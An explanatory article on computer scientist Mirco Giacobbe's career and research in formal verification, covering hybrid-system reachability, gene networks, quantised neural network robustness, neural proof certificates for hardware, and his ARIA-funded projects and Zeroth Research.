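# Mirco Giacobbe: career and research in formal methods, from IST Austria to Birmingham

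## Career at IST Austria, Oxford and Birmingham, and the problem of proving systems safe

Mirco Giacobbe is a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham who develops automatic ways to prove that software, hardware and control systems behave as intended. On his personal page, *Mirco Giacobbe*, he describes the method as "combining ideas from machine learning and automated reasoning". In much of his recent work, a neural network proposes a proof and a logic-based program checks it. He also heads Zeroth Research, a non-profit in Birmingham that builds software for the same purpose.

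A designer can run a system many times without learning what it will do the next time. Most systems have far more possible runs than anyone could try, often infinitely many, and a run that nobody tried may fail.

### Testing and proof

Testing cannot show that the program "while x > 0, subtract 1", where x is a whole number, always stops. A tester could start it at 5 and see it stop after five steps, then try 1,000 and a million, and every run would stop. But there are infinitely many starting values, and no finite set of tests can cover them all.

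A single step of the loop is enough to prove that the program stops from every starting value. The loop runs only when x is above 0, and each step reduces x by 1. A whole number cannot keep falling by 1 and stay above 0, so the loop must end. Here x is a ranking function, a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that every possible behaviour of a modelled system meets a stated requirement. The specification is the requirement written in a precise formal language. In the example, it is that the program stops from every starting value. The model is the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that the proof applies to. In the example, it consists of a whole number and a loop that nothing else interferes with. A certificate is a function of the system's state that proves the specification if it passes a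 set of local checks, such as whether its value gets smaller after every step. Ranking functions are certificates that prove a program stops.

Checking a certificate is usually much easier than finding one. Suppose someone proposes 10 − x for the countdown. When x falls from 5 to 4, the value of 10 − x rises from 5 to 6, so the state x = 5 is a counterexample and the proposal fails. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical and arithmetical formula can be satisfied, can look for such states automatically. It would find none for the function x. Guessing the right function is easy for a countdown, but for a chip or a robot's controller it is the hard part, and much of Giacobbe's research is about automating it.

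The proof holds for the model, and the real program may differ from it. In the standard 64-bit floating-point format, the values a computer can store near 10¹⁷ are about 16 apart, so subtracting 1 from 10¹⁷ and rounding gives 10¹⁷ again. If the countdown stored x in this format, it would run forever from 10¹⁷, even though the proof about whole numbers is correct.

### Doctorate, Oxford and Birmingham

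Giacobbe earned a doctorate in 2019 at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (IST Austria), near Vienna, supervised by Thomas Henzinger. Goran Frehse and Radu Grosu sat on the committee. In the thesis, *Automatic time-unbounded reachability analysis of hybrid systems*, dated 30 September, Giacobbe developed ways to prove that a hybrid system never reaches a bad state, however long it runs. Hybrid systems combine continuous change with discrete switches, such as a room's temperature and the thermostat that turns the heating on and off.

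Henzinger was a co-author throughout these years. He and Giacobbe wrote a 2015 paper on networks of genes with Ashutosh Gupta, Călin Guet, Tiago Paixão and Tatjana Petrov, which won a best paper award at the TACAS conference. Mathias Lechner joined them for a 2020 paper on neural networks that store their numbers in few bits. The work on rooms, genes and neural networks involved much the same task each time, which was to find an algorithm to reason about all the behaviours of a mathematical model from outside ordinary programming.

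Giacobbe then took a postdoctoral post at Oxford. His Oxford page, *Mirco Giacobbe*, lists two research groups, System Verification and Control and Verification, and an interest in "neuro-symbolic" methods, which combine neural networks with logic. His senior colleagues were Daniel Kroening, with whom he wrote on software, and Alessandro Abate, with whom he wrote on control systems and software. Diptarko Roy, who was starting a long run of joint papers with Abate and Giacobbe, worked with them on proofs that programs with random choices stop. Giacobbe also wrote with Edoardo Bacci and David Parker on controllers that learn by trial and error. His paper with Lechner had been about verifying a neural network, and at Oxford he also began to use neural networks to find proofs, working with Abate and Kroening.

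The Oxford page has no dates for the post. The two selected papers listed there are from 2021, but Giacobbe published a paper with Abate, Daniele Ahmed and Andrea Peruffo in 2020, so the collaboration had begun within about a year of the doctorate.

In May 2026, Giacobbe's personal page listed him as an Associate Professor at the University of Birmingham. In June, the university's staff page, *Dr Mirco Giacobbe PhD*, still listed him as a Lecturer in the Theory of Computation group, teaching a course on computer-aided verification. The most likely explanation is that the university promoted Giacobbe but did not update his title on the staff page, even though the page lists papers from 2026. Neither page dates the appointment or the promotion, but Giacobbe must have arrived by September 2024, when a project under his name began at the university.

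Many of the Oxford collaborations continued. Giacobbe kept working with Abate and Roy on random systems, and he worked with Abate and Yannik Schnitzer on replacing a large system with a smaller one that behaves in the same way. Kroening, Abhinandan Pal and Michael Tautschnig were his co-authors on neural networks that supply proofs about hardware. A newer collaboration is with Delft University of Technology. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2025), by Grigory Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, extended learned certificates to random systems that change continuously in time. Neustroev later joined Zeroth Research. The common theme of Giacobbe's Birmingham years is certificates, especially those a machine can learn.

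### The ARIA projects

Most of Giacobbe's recent funding comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research in the United Kingdom. ARIA funds four of the five projects under Giacobbe's name on the University of Birmingham's research portal.

| Project | Giacobbe's role | Planned dates | Funder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic | Principal investigator | 16 September 2024 to 30 September 2026 | ARIA |
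| Safeguarded AI TA3: AstraZeneca + Birmingham | Co-investigator, with L. Stella leading | 27 January 2025 to 26 April 2026 | ARIA |
| Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification | Co-investigator, with Pascal Berrang leading | 1 April 2025 to 30 September 2026 | ARIA |
| Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification | Principal investigator | 1 September 2025 to 28 February 2027 | ARIA |
| Neural Software Verification | Principal investigator | 1 September 2025 to 31 December 2026 | None named |

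"Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic" belongs to the theory part of Safeguarded AI, a £59m ARIA programme. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about how a system behaves over time, such as "every request is eventually answered". Supermartingale certificates apply to random systems, and their expected value obeys a bound at each step. For example, if the countdown subtracted 1 two times out of three and added 1 otherwise, x would sometimes rise but would fall by 1/3 per step on average.

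Four months before the project began, *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) presented the first such certificate for all omega-regular properties, a broad class of requirements on infinite runs that includes linear temporal logic. The project very probably grew out of that result. ARIA's request to the theory teams was wider. According to its list of theory projects for *Safeguarded AI*, they were to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write models of the world, specifications with probabilities, neural network controllers and proof certificates. ARIA wanted certificates that a machine can check efficiently, each showing that a particular controller meets its specification in a particular model of the world.

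Pascal Berrang, a computer security researcher at Birmingham, leads the project "Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification", with Giacobbe and Yang Zhang as partners. According to Berrang's homepage, the project aims to verify safety guarantees without revealing sensitive details of the model or data. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. A company could then show a regulator that its controller meets a safety specification while keeping the controller secret.

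This is hard because an ordinary certificate is a function of the system's state, and anyone who checks it needs to see how the system moves from one state to the next. Ammann also points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that an outside party needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question and not a different one. A regulator who cannot look inside the controller has to get that assurance from the cryptography too.

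"Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification" is outside the programme. It is one of 15 "opportunity seeds", grants of up to £500,000 for research related to mathematics and AI safety, and Giacobbe shares it with Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* gives the project's title and both names but does not describe its aims. Giacobbe's earlier papers with Kroening, Pal and Tautschnig are about hardware designs, but it is unclear whether the project continues that work.

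### How ARIA changed course

While these projects were running, ARIA changed the programme that most of them belong to. In early 2024, it originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, and to persuade the world that powerful AI should only be deployed through one. ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. TA1 was the scaffolding of theory and software, TA2 was machine learning, with £18m for one non-profit organisation, and TA3 was applications.

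ARIA cancelled the machine learning area in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. A dedicated team to teach models the skills the programme needed therefore seemed much less valuable, since general-purpose models would soon have many of them anyway. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that the competition would end with no winner. ARIA moved the £18m to tooling.

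Ammann also gives a political reason, which is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser.

ARIA also redirected the work on applications towards cybersecurity. It dropped the planned second phase for physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains, but let the existing first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the fast progress of AI had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk models "might not be made openly available". The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service, and such a demonstration matters less once those models are openly available. By December 2026, ARIA's funding page for *Safeguarded AI* had an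 open call for teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each system they verify.

For Giacobbe the change looks mostly favourable. Of the projects in the table, only the one with AstraZeneca belonged to the old applications area, and it lost the chance to compete for a second phase. When the director changed, ARIA left the tooling teams' contracts, money and objectives as they were. It also widened their area's scope from control systems to software and hardware verification, on which Giacobbe already worked. Ammann also gives learned certificates a clear place in the new thesis. Where nobody can write a proof by hand, as for a neural network that controls a power grid, AI would search for a certificate and a small trusted program would check it. Two of Giacobbe's papers are on the thesis's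 short reading list. Ammann presents the method as a promising alternative, and none of this shows that it works on a power grid. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### Zeroth Research

Berrang, the co-founder and chief technology officer of Zeroth Research, dates its launch to 1 July 2025. Giacobbe is its chief executive, according to his profile on Manifund, a website through which donors fund charitable projects.

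*Making Intelligent Systems Safe, with Mathematical Certainty*, published on Zeroth Research's own website, divides the dangers into two kinds. Modelling risks come from wrong or overly strict assumptions about a system's environment; a small example is the countdown that never stops because of rounding. Alignment risks come from a gap between what a system does and what its designer, user or regulator intended. To address these risks, the organisation proposes that engineers first write a model and a specification that others can audit. A learning algorithm would then produce both the controller and a certificate for it. Monitoring would continue after deployment, partly to check whether the model's assumptions still hold.

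The staff come from verification and security, and several had already worked with Giacobbe or Berrang. The proposal on Manifund, *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, lists nine people: Giacobbe, Berrang, Manino, Neustroev, Luca Arnaboldi, Marco Casadio, Marek Chalupa, Simon Schmidt and Ayberk Tosun. Roy takes part from the University of Birmingham, as do Alberto Griggio, Giulia Sindoni, Fajar Haifani and Stefano Tonetta from FBK, a research institute in Trento, Italy. The team's record includes Symbiotic, an award-winning software verifier, and MathSAT, an industrial-quality SMT solver.

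In the proposal, the team names the "curse of dimensionality" as its biggest challenge. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so ten variables with a hundred possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations. A certificate avoids listing them, but someone still has to find the certificate and check that it holds for every combination. The team cites preliminary results at leading conferences, in areas from automatic control to hardware design, and promises to test the ideas at scale.

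Most of the money comes from ARIA. Zeroth Research holds a grant under the part of Safeguarded AI that covers software infrastructure (TA1.2) and the ways people interact with it (TA1.3). Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* put the total for that call at £14.2m, for an expected three to six teams building tools for tasks such as proof checking and version control. The Manifund proposal lists £1,168,007 from ARIA, without a breakdown by project. An even share of the £14.2m would be at least £2.3m, so this may be a smaller award or only part of one.

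Zeroth Research had over a million pounds in public grants but asked private donors for more because of cash flow, according to the proposal. Payments on two existing grants were "currently in arrears", and the new money would let it pay salaries, bills and subcontractors on time. The phrase could mean that the payments were late, or that the funder paid only after the organisation had spent the money, which is common with grants. A new non-profit without reserves would be short of cash in either case. The proposal also mentions travel, computing power and work beyond the end of the current projects.

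Giacobbe's Manifund account shows a $128,000 donation to the project, under the title "Formal Certification Technologies for AI Safety", and a withdrawal of the same amount about a month later. When a commenter, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, asked which research came closest to the plan, Giacobbe named *Neural Model Checking* (2024), written with Kroening, Pal and Tautschnig, and his paper with Neustroev and Lukina on random systems in continuous time.

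## Work with Henzinger's group on hybrid systems, gene networks and quantised neural networks

The main question of Giacobbe's doctorate was whether a hybrid system can ever reach a bad state, however long it runs. One example in the thesis is an air conditioner when it is 30 degrees outside. The room starts at 25 degrees with the machine off, and warms up. The thermostat may turn the machine on once the temperature passes 26 and must do so by 27. It turns the machine off somewhere between 24 and 23. A differential equation describes how the temperature changes, and each switch replaces one equation with another.

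### Why exact computation and time limits fall short

The question is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, which means that no algorithm can always stop with the right answer. An algorithm exists if all the variables are clocks that run at the same constant speed, but the question becomes undecidable if two variables can have different constant speeds. It is therefore undecidable even for linear hybrid automata, the simplest class in the thesis, where linear inequalities limit how fast each variable changes and the limits do not depend on the variables' current values.

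Tools such as SpaceEx and Flow* avoid the difficulty by computing which states the system can reach up to a chosen time. This can reveal a failure within that time, but it cannot rule out a later one, however long the limit.

Giacobbe instead computed a simpler, larger set that contains every reachable state. The system is safe forever if this set contains no bad states, but a bad state in the set may be a false alarm. To cover unlimited time, the computation must also reach a fixpoint, where further steps add no new states.

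### Choosing the shape

The larger sets in the thesis are template polyhedra, flat-sided shapes whose faces can only point in directions from a fixed list, the template. For each direction, the tool finds how far the reachable states extend and puts a face there. In two dimensions, a template of four directions gives boxes, and adding the diagonals gives octagons. A tool can quickly check whether one of these shapes lies inside another by comparing one number per face. But the user had to choose the directions, and a poor choice causes false alarms.

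Suppose x and y both start at 0, then x grows at speed 1 and y grows at any speed between 0.5 and 1. The system can never reach the bad point x = 1, y = 3, because y never overtakes x. But both variables grow without limit, so the tightest box around the reachable states is bounded only by x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, and it contains the bad point.

The next step adds one diagonal direction, y − x. Its largest value over the reachable states is 0, so the new face is y − x ≤ 0. At the bad point y − x is 2, so this face excludes the point for all time. It would not exclude a second bad point at x = 3, y = 1, where y − x is −2. A second round could add x − 2y ≤ 0, which holds because y is always at least half of x. At the second bad point x − 2y is 1, so this face excludes it.

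Giacobbe worked out how to find such directions automatically, with Sergiy Bogomolov, Frehse and Henzinger. The procedure is a loop:

1. The tool explores the system with the current template, which can be empty at the start. If it arrives at a fixpoint without touching a bad state, the system is safe.
2. Otherwise it produces a path, a sequence of switches that seems to lead to a bad state.
3. The tool solves an optimisation problem to find out whether any real run follows the path. If one does, the system is unsafe.
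4. If none does, the solution gives a half-space for each step, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The first contains all the states where the path can begin, each later one contains everything the system can reach from the one before, and the last rules out the bad state. The tool adds the directions of these boundaries to the template and starts again.

The new directions remove every false alarm with the same sequence of switches, however long the system waits between them.

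The tool needs a half-space at every step because small errors build up. In one of the thesis's examples, an ellipse extends 0.5 from its centre along x and 1 along y, and turns by 45 degrees at each step. A tool could draw a box around the ellipse, then at each step turn the box and draw a new one around the result. After two turns, the box would extend 1.5 in both directions, while the ellipse would extend only 1 along x and 0.5 along y.

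Giacobbe proved that suitable half-spaces exist for every false path if the constraints are all linear or all describe closed, bounded convex sets, so refinement never gets stuck on a single path. The loop as a whole may still run forever, because there may always be another false path or new state.

### Systems that move in curves

The method applies directly to convex hybrid automata, in which the limits on speed can form a curved shape, such as a ball, but cannot depend on the current state. The air conditioner is outside this class because a room warms more slowly as it approaches 30 degrees. The thesis has two further methods for systems like this, which have linear differential equations.

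Giacobbe developed conic abstraction with Bogomolov, Hui Kong and Henzinger. The method divides the state space into cones in which the direction of motion changes only slightly. It always terminates for a class of systems that do not oscillate, but only if they have no switches.

Space-time interpolation, which Giacobbe developed with Frehse and Henzinger, divides time into intervals and refines both the intervals and the template. In his thesis, Giacobbe tests the method on an outward spiral. With a fixed octagonal template, intervals of 1/64 of a time unit were short enough to avoid the bad region, but the computation never reached a fixpoint. When the tool could also add directions to the template, intervals of 1/16 were enough, and it found a fixpoint at time 6.25, after about one full turn.

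### Results against other tools

The main competing tool for linear hybrid automata was PHAVer, which also handles unlimited time. The competing tool for space-time interpolation was Ariadne. The table gives total running times for a selection of safe systems.

| Problem | Size | Giacobbe's method | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fischer's protocol, which stops processes from using a resource at once | 4 processes | 34 s | PHAVer, 135 s |
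| Fischer's protocol | 5 processes | 860 s | PHAVer, 78,807 s |
| Cruise control for a line of cars | 7 cars | 573 s | PHAVer, no answer in 24 hours |
| Clock synchronisation over a network | 17 clocks | 240 s | PHAVer, no answer in 24 hours |
| Room heating (conic abstraction) | 3 rooms | 2.4 s at the best setting | PHAVer, no answer in 24 hours |
| Filtered oscillator (space-time) | 4 variables | 2.8 s | Ariadne, 151 s |
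| Filtered oscillator (space-time) | 6 variables | 13 s | Ariadne, no answer in 1,000 s |

On the first three kinds of problem, counting safe and unsafe versions, the tool solved all 28 linear cases when it started from an empty template, while PHAVer solved 17. In the thesis's figures, PHAVer is slightly ahead on two of the smallest cases, although Giacobbe wrote that the tool always outperformed it. The tool also solved 12 cases with quadratic constraints, which PHAVer does not support, but the guarantee is weaker for these because the tool used a numerical solver.

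Much of the gain came from using few directions. For five processes, the tool found 2,335 directions and finished in about 14 minutes, but it timed out when it started from the full octagonal template, which has about 256,000 directions.

### Gene networks

Giacobbe had already used a loop that learns from counterexamples in the prize-winning paper on genes, *Model Checking Gene Regulatory Networks* (Giacobbe, Guet and colleagues, 2014). The paper studies a model by the biologist Andreas Wagner in which each gene is either on or off. Active genes push other genes towards on or off, each push with its own weight. At every step, a gene is on if the total push on it exceeds its threshold.

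Mutations change the weights. In the paper's model, one DNA sequence gives the largest weight, and the weight falls in proportion to the number of letters that differ from that sequence. Robustness is the probability that a network drawn at random from the mutated population still has a desired property. Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007) had used the same kind of model in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology* to study how robustness can evolve. Giacobbe and colleagues extended the definition to any property expressible in temporal logic, such as genes that keep switching on and off.

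In the paper's smallest example, genes A and B suppress each other and each sustains itself. The desired property is that if only one gene is on, it stays on and the other stays off. This holds, for example, when both thresholds are 0.6, all weights are 0.3 and the constant input to each gene is 2/3. If only B is on, its total is 2/3 + 0.3, or about 0.97, so it stays on. A's total is 2/3 − 0.3, or about 0.37, so it stays off. But if B's constant input dropped to 0.2, its total would be 0.5 and it would switch off.

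Biologists usually estimated robustness by drawing many networks at random and running each one. The new tool first used an SMT solver to find a run that breaks the property, excluded all weights that allow that run, and repeated the search until no such run was left. This produced a formula that is true of exactly the weights for which the property holds. The tool could then test each sampled network by evaluating the formula.

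This was faster on six of eight networks, by up to about three times. Computing the formula takes time, so the method saves time only with many samples, about 120,000 for the two genes and over a million for a ring of seven. The formula is exact, but the robustness figure is a statistical estimate because it comes from sampling.

### Quantised neural networks

The last paper from this period, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner's *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), used an SMT solver to verify quantised neural networks. Quantisation replaces a network's real numbers with small integers so that it can run on cheap, low-power chips. With two bits for the fractional part, for example, every number has to be a multiple of 1/4, so 0.8 becomes 0.75. At the time, the complete verifiers for such networks either treated the numbers as real or handled only one-bit networks.

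They wrote the network's integer arithmetic as a formula over strings of bits, exactly as the chip would compute it. The formula also states that the input is close to a given image but that the network classifies it differently. Any solution the solver finds is an adversarial attack, a tiny change to the image that changes the network's classification. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network is robust for that image.

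Regrouping the terms of long sums in the formula made the solver Boolector much faster. Hardware adds the terms one after another, but the researchers split each sum into halves, and split those again, which gives the same result. For a network with 6-bit numbers, this cut the median time per image from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. With 7 or more bits, the ordinary layout always hit the 16-hour limit, while the new one took a median of 1 hour 29 minutes at 7 bits and almost 9 hours at 10. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits.

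The main finding was that more bits do not always make a network more robust, because rounding with an extra bit can turn a right decision into a wrong one. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. A decision that depends on whether this number is above 0.3 is therefore right with one bit, wrong with two and right again with three.

The researchers tested a network of 890 neurons that reads handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by at most one or two grey levels. On average, robustness rose with precision, from 69.7% of images at 6 bits to 91.4% at 9 and 10, but some images were safe at 7 bits and open to attack at 9 and 10. Verifying the real-valued network and assuming that the result carried over to the quantised one would have wrongly passed 25% of the images at 6 bits and 0.4% at 10 bits. Most of the wrongly passed images at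 6 bits were probably misread even without an attack, since the 6-bit network misread 26.6% of all images that way.

In a second test, on a network that predicts students' maths scores, the largest possible gap between the predicted scores of two students who differ only in gender was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average error hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this. A 2019 preprint of the paper also covered a controller that balances an inverted pendulum, but the published version leaves it out.

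The largest network had 2,238 neurons. At 6 bits the method proved it robust for 99% of the tested images, but at 7 bits or more every attempt timed out. Later in 2020, Henzinger, Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Even so, their three improvements to the solver-based approach made it several orders of magnitude faster than existing tools on robustness tests. *QVIP* (2022) used integer linear programming instead.

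Giacobbe returned to the encoding in *Neural Model Checking* (2024), where the solver checks networks that serve as certificates. Negative numbers greatly slowed the solver, so he and his co-authors rearranged the sums to multiply only non-negative numbers and subtract once at the end.

### How much the benchmarks show

The best evidence in these comparisons is how running times grow. On the safe version of Fischer's protocol, the new tool's time grew less than 30-fold at each step from three processes to four and then to five, while PHAVer's grew about 108-fold and then 584-fold. The team also knew PHAVer well, since Frehse, who wrote it, was a co-author of the paper.

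On an oscillator with ten variables, space-time interpolation took 158 seconds, while Flow* took 9.1 and SpaceEx 0.36. These times are hard to compare because space-time interpolation gives a guarantee for unlimited time, while the other two tools covered only the first four time units and at most ten switches.

Outside comparisons have not established how Lyse, the tool from the work on templates, ranks against similar tools. *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report* (2017) describes a friendly competition between Lyse, PHAVer and two other tools. The organisers declined to rank them because the problems were too diverse. Lyse took part again in 2019, and Giacobbe co-authored that year's report, *ARCH-COMP19 category report* (Frehse, Abate and colleagues, 2019). *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) lists only BACH, SAT-Reach and XSpeed as participants, so it does not show whether they are better than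 Lyse.

None of these results can be safely extended to much larger systems. The conic method verified a system of five heated rooms in under eight hours, but for six rooms it had produced no answer after 24 hours.

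## Training neural networks to supply proofs

The tools in Giacobbe's thesis built each proof directly, by computing a set that contains every state the system can reach. At Oxford, he began working on another method, training a small neural network to serve as the proof certificate and using a solver to check it.

### Lyapunov functions and the loop

In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), Abate, Ahmed and colleagues trained networks to be Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at a resting point. A Lyapunov function is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. For example, suppose x halves at every step. The resting point is 0, and V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function. When x goes from 2 to 1, V falls from 4 to 1.

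The systems in the paper move continuously, so V has to have a negative rate of change instead of falling at each step. In one of them, x changes at the rate −x + xy and y at the rate −y. The aim was to prove that this system settles at the origin from anywhere in a circle of radius 100. The network had two neurons, each of which squared a weighted sum of x and y, and its output V was the sum of the two squares. Training meant choosing the four weights, in a loop:

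1. The learner takes random points in the circle and adjusts the weights until V is positive and falling at all of them.
2. The SMT solver Z3 searches the whole circle for a point, other than the origin, where V is not positive or not falling.
3. If Z3 finds one, the learner adds it to the sample, along with 20 random points nearby, and trains again.
4. If Z3 proves that there is no such point, V is a Lyapunov function for the whole circle.

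The function x² + y² fails despite having the right form, because it rises at a rate of 192 at x = 10, y = 2. The function x² + 2500y², which puts much more weight on y, falls everywhere in the circle except at the origin. In the paper's run, Z3 rejected two candidates and accepted the third.

The method proved stability out to a radius of at least 100 on all four test systems, which had two or three variables each, in 0.3 to 33 seconds. Two earlier solver-based methods timed out beyond a radius of 1. One of them, Neural Lyapunov Control (2019), also trained networks in a loop with a solver, but left out a small region around the resting point. SOSTOOLS, which uses numerical optimisation, reached a radius of 800 on one system where the new method reached 500. It did worse on the other three, and Z3 could not confirm its answer in time on two of those.

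### What happens when training fails

The proof does not depend on how the learner found the certificate, because the solver checks every state in the model. If training gets stuck or misses an important region, this only causes delay. A bug in the training software therefore cannot make a false proof pass, but a bug in the solver or a mistake in translating the system into a formula could.

The loop is not guaranteed to end, so the team stopped it after 100 rounds. A run that reaches this limit leaves open whether the system is stable. Counterexamples refute only the candidate function and do not show that the system is unstable. For example, the function x² + y² rises at x = 10, y = 2, but the system still comes to rest from there.

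In *Neural Termination Analysis*, Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021) trained neural networks as ranking functions for Java programs. With seven neurons, their tool proved termination for about 77% of 110 programs from existing benchmarks, compared with 89% for the best competing tool. It did much better than the competing tools on 14 programs that the team wrote to show its tool's strengths.

The failures had several causes. Some programs produced too little training data. For example, the loop "while x > 0, replace x with −2x + 10" runs more than once only if x starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another program needed a ranking function that depends on whether a number is odd or even, which these networks could not express.

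Sometimes the learner found a correct ranking function and the solver still rejected it. Suppose a program keeps two variables, i and j, equal while both count up to 100. The function 100 − j falls in every real run. But without an invariant stating that i and j are equal, the solver can pick the state i = 5, j = 50, which the program never reaches. The next step sets both variables to 6, so 100 − j rises from 50 to 94 and the solver rejects the function.

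### Other uses of learning

Three further papers use learning to produce something other than a certificate of this kind. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) trained a network as a simpler substitute for a system's equations and used a solver to prove a limit on its error. If the substitute is safe even with errors of that size, so is the original system.

*Bisimulation Learning* (2024), written by Giacobbe with Abate and Schnitzer, describes how to learn a grouping of states that behave alike, which gives a smaller system to verify.

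In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (2021), Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker started from a controller that had learned by trial and error. Only the controller was learned, and an algorithm computed the proof, which was a set of template polyhedra.

### Neural model checking

*Neural Model Checking* applies the loop to hardware designs written in SystemVerilog. Its main example is a controller for a buffer that holds up to seven packets. The controller fills the buffer one packet at a time, empties it, and repeats. The specification requires the buffer to be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often.

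A run violates this specification if, after some point, the buffer is never full or never empty. A program turns the negated specification into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step. This one has three states. It starts in a waiting state, which it can leave at any time for one of two marked states. It can stay in the first marked state only while the buffer is not full, and in the second only while the buffer is not empty. A run violates the specification exactly when the automaton can visit marked states infinitely often on that run.

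The tool runs the design and the automaton together on the same clock. A combined state consists of the values in the chip's registers and the automaton's current state. The tool must then determine whether any combined run can keep visiting marked states forever.

To rule this out, the tool searches for a function V of the combined state that never increases and that decreases at every step from a marked state. A chip has finitely many states, so V can take only finitely many values and cannot keep decreasing. Every run therefore visits marked states only finitely often, so no run violates the specification.

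In the first marked state of the example, V can be one more than the number of clock cycles until the buffer is next full. Just after the buffer drops from seven packets to six, V is 14, because it takes six cycles to empty the buffer and seven to fill it. V then falls by 1 per cycle and reaches 1 when the buffer is full, at which point the automaton has no further move. The second marked state works the same way, with "empty" in place of "full". In the waiting state V is always 14, so it never rises when the automaton moves to a marked state.

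The tool simulates the combined system from random states with random inputs and records each step. The training loss measures how far V breaks the conditions on these steps. It has to reach exactly zero, because any remaining loss means that at least one recorded step is a counterexample. In most machine learning, a small loss is good enough. The standard network has two hidden layers, with 8 and 5 neurons, and separate weights for each state of the automaton.

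The tool quantises the trained network and uses the solver Bitwuzla to check whether any single step of the combined system breaks a condition. Bitwuzla checks the quantised network, so rounding errors cannot make the proof wrong. If Bitwuzla finds a counterexample, the tool adds it to the data and trains the network again.

### Results on 194 hardware tasks

The team tested the method on 194 tasks, made by varying the size of ten common designs such as counters, display controllers and a serial transmitter. All the properties were about liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens or keeps happening. Each tool had five hours per task.

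The neural method solved 180 tasks, or 93%. Of the two commercial tools, which the paper does not name, one solved 156 and the other solved none. Among the academic tools, nuXmv solved 117 and ABC solved 57. With under eight minutes per task, the neural method solved as many tasks as nuXmv did with five hours. The figure in the paper's introduction, "60 % more tasks than ABC", is an average gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase.

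The growth in running times is more informative. On three successive sizes of a seven-segment display controller, nuXmv's time rose from 70 seconds to 1,405 and then 11,605, while the neural method's rose from 24 to 38 and then 47. On the serial transmitter tasks, which involve little arithmetic, the neural method took between half a minute and half an hour, while the other tools that solved them took at most a few seconds.

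Ten of the 14 failures were on a single design, a VGA display controller, where training never reached zero loss. A different arrangement, with one network for all the automaton's states, solved nine of these ten but failed on 61% of all tasks. The team solved all but five tasks with at least one of the arrangements it tried.

The tool needed to retrain on counterexamples in only four tasks. In the rest, either the first network, trained on random data, passed the check, or the attempt failed without a counterexample. Checking took longer than training in 97% of tasks, so a faster solver would probably help more than a better learner.

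### Adding invariants

The 2024 method required the ranking conditions to hold in every state, including states the chip can never reach. This is the same difficulty as with the variables i and j, and it also kept the method from proving safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) solved this by training one network to supply both a ranking function and an invariant.

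Their example is a counter c that starts at 0 and rises by 1 each cycle. Signal a is on while c is below 60, and signal b is on when c is 60. The specification is that a stays on until b comes on, which holds when the counter starts at 0. But if the chip started at c = 61, both signals would be off, violating the specification immediately. The automaton would then stay in a marked state forever. No ranking function can keep falling forever, so the proof has to exclude such states.

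The new network assigns a whole number to each combined state, and the learner also chooses a threshold. The invariant consists of all states at or below the threshold. Every starting state must be in the invariant. When the system moves on from a state in the invariant, the number must not rise, and it must fall if that state is marked. Since the number never rises, the system cannot leave the invariant. In the example, the number can be 61 − c until b comes on and 0 afterwards, with a threshold of 61. States where a violation has happened or is about to happen get numbers above 61.

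The team also replaced gradient descent, the usual way to train networks. The new learner uses Gurobi, an optimisation program, to search for whole-number weights that satisfy every condition on the data at once. The learner starts with a linear function and no data, and gets all its data from counterexamples. If no suitable weights exist, it adds a neuron and tries again, up to five times. Linear functions alone solved 48% of the tasks, while the full method solved 87%.

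The new benchmark has 634 tasks. The table shows how many each tool solved within five hours per task.

| Property | Tasks | 2025 method | 2024 method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 206 | 190 | Not supported | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 172 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both together | 209 | 172 | Not supported | 154 | 129 | 96 |

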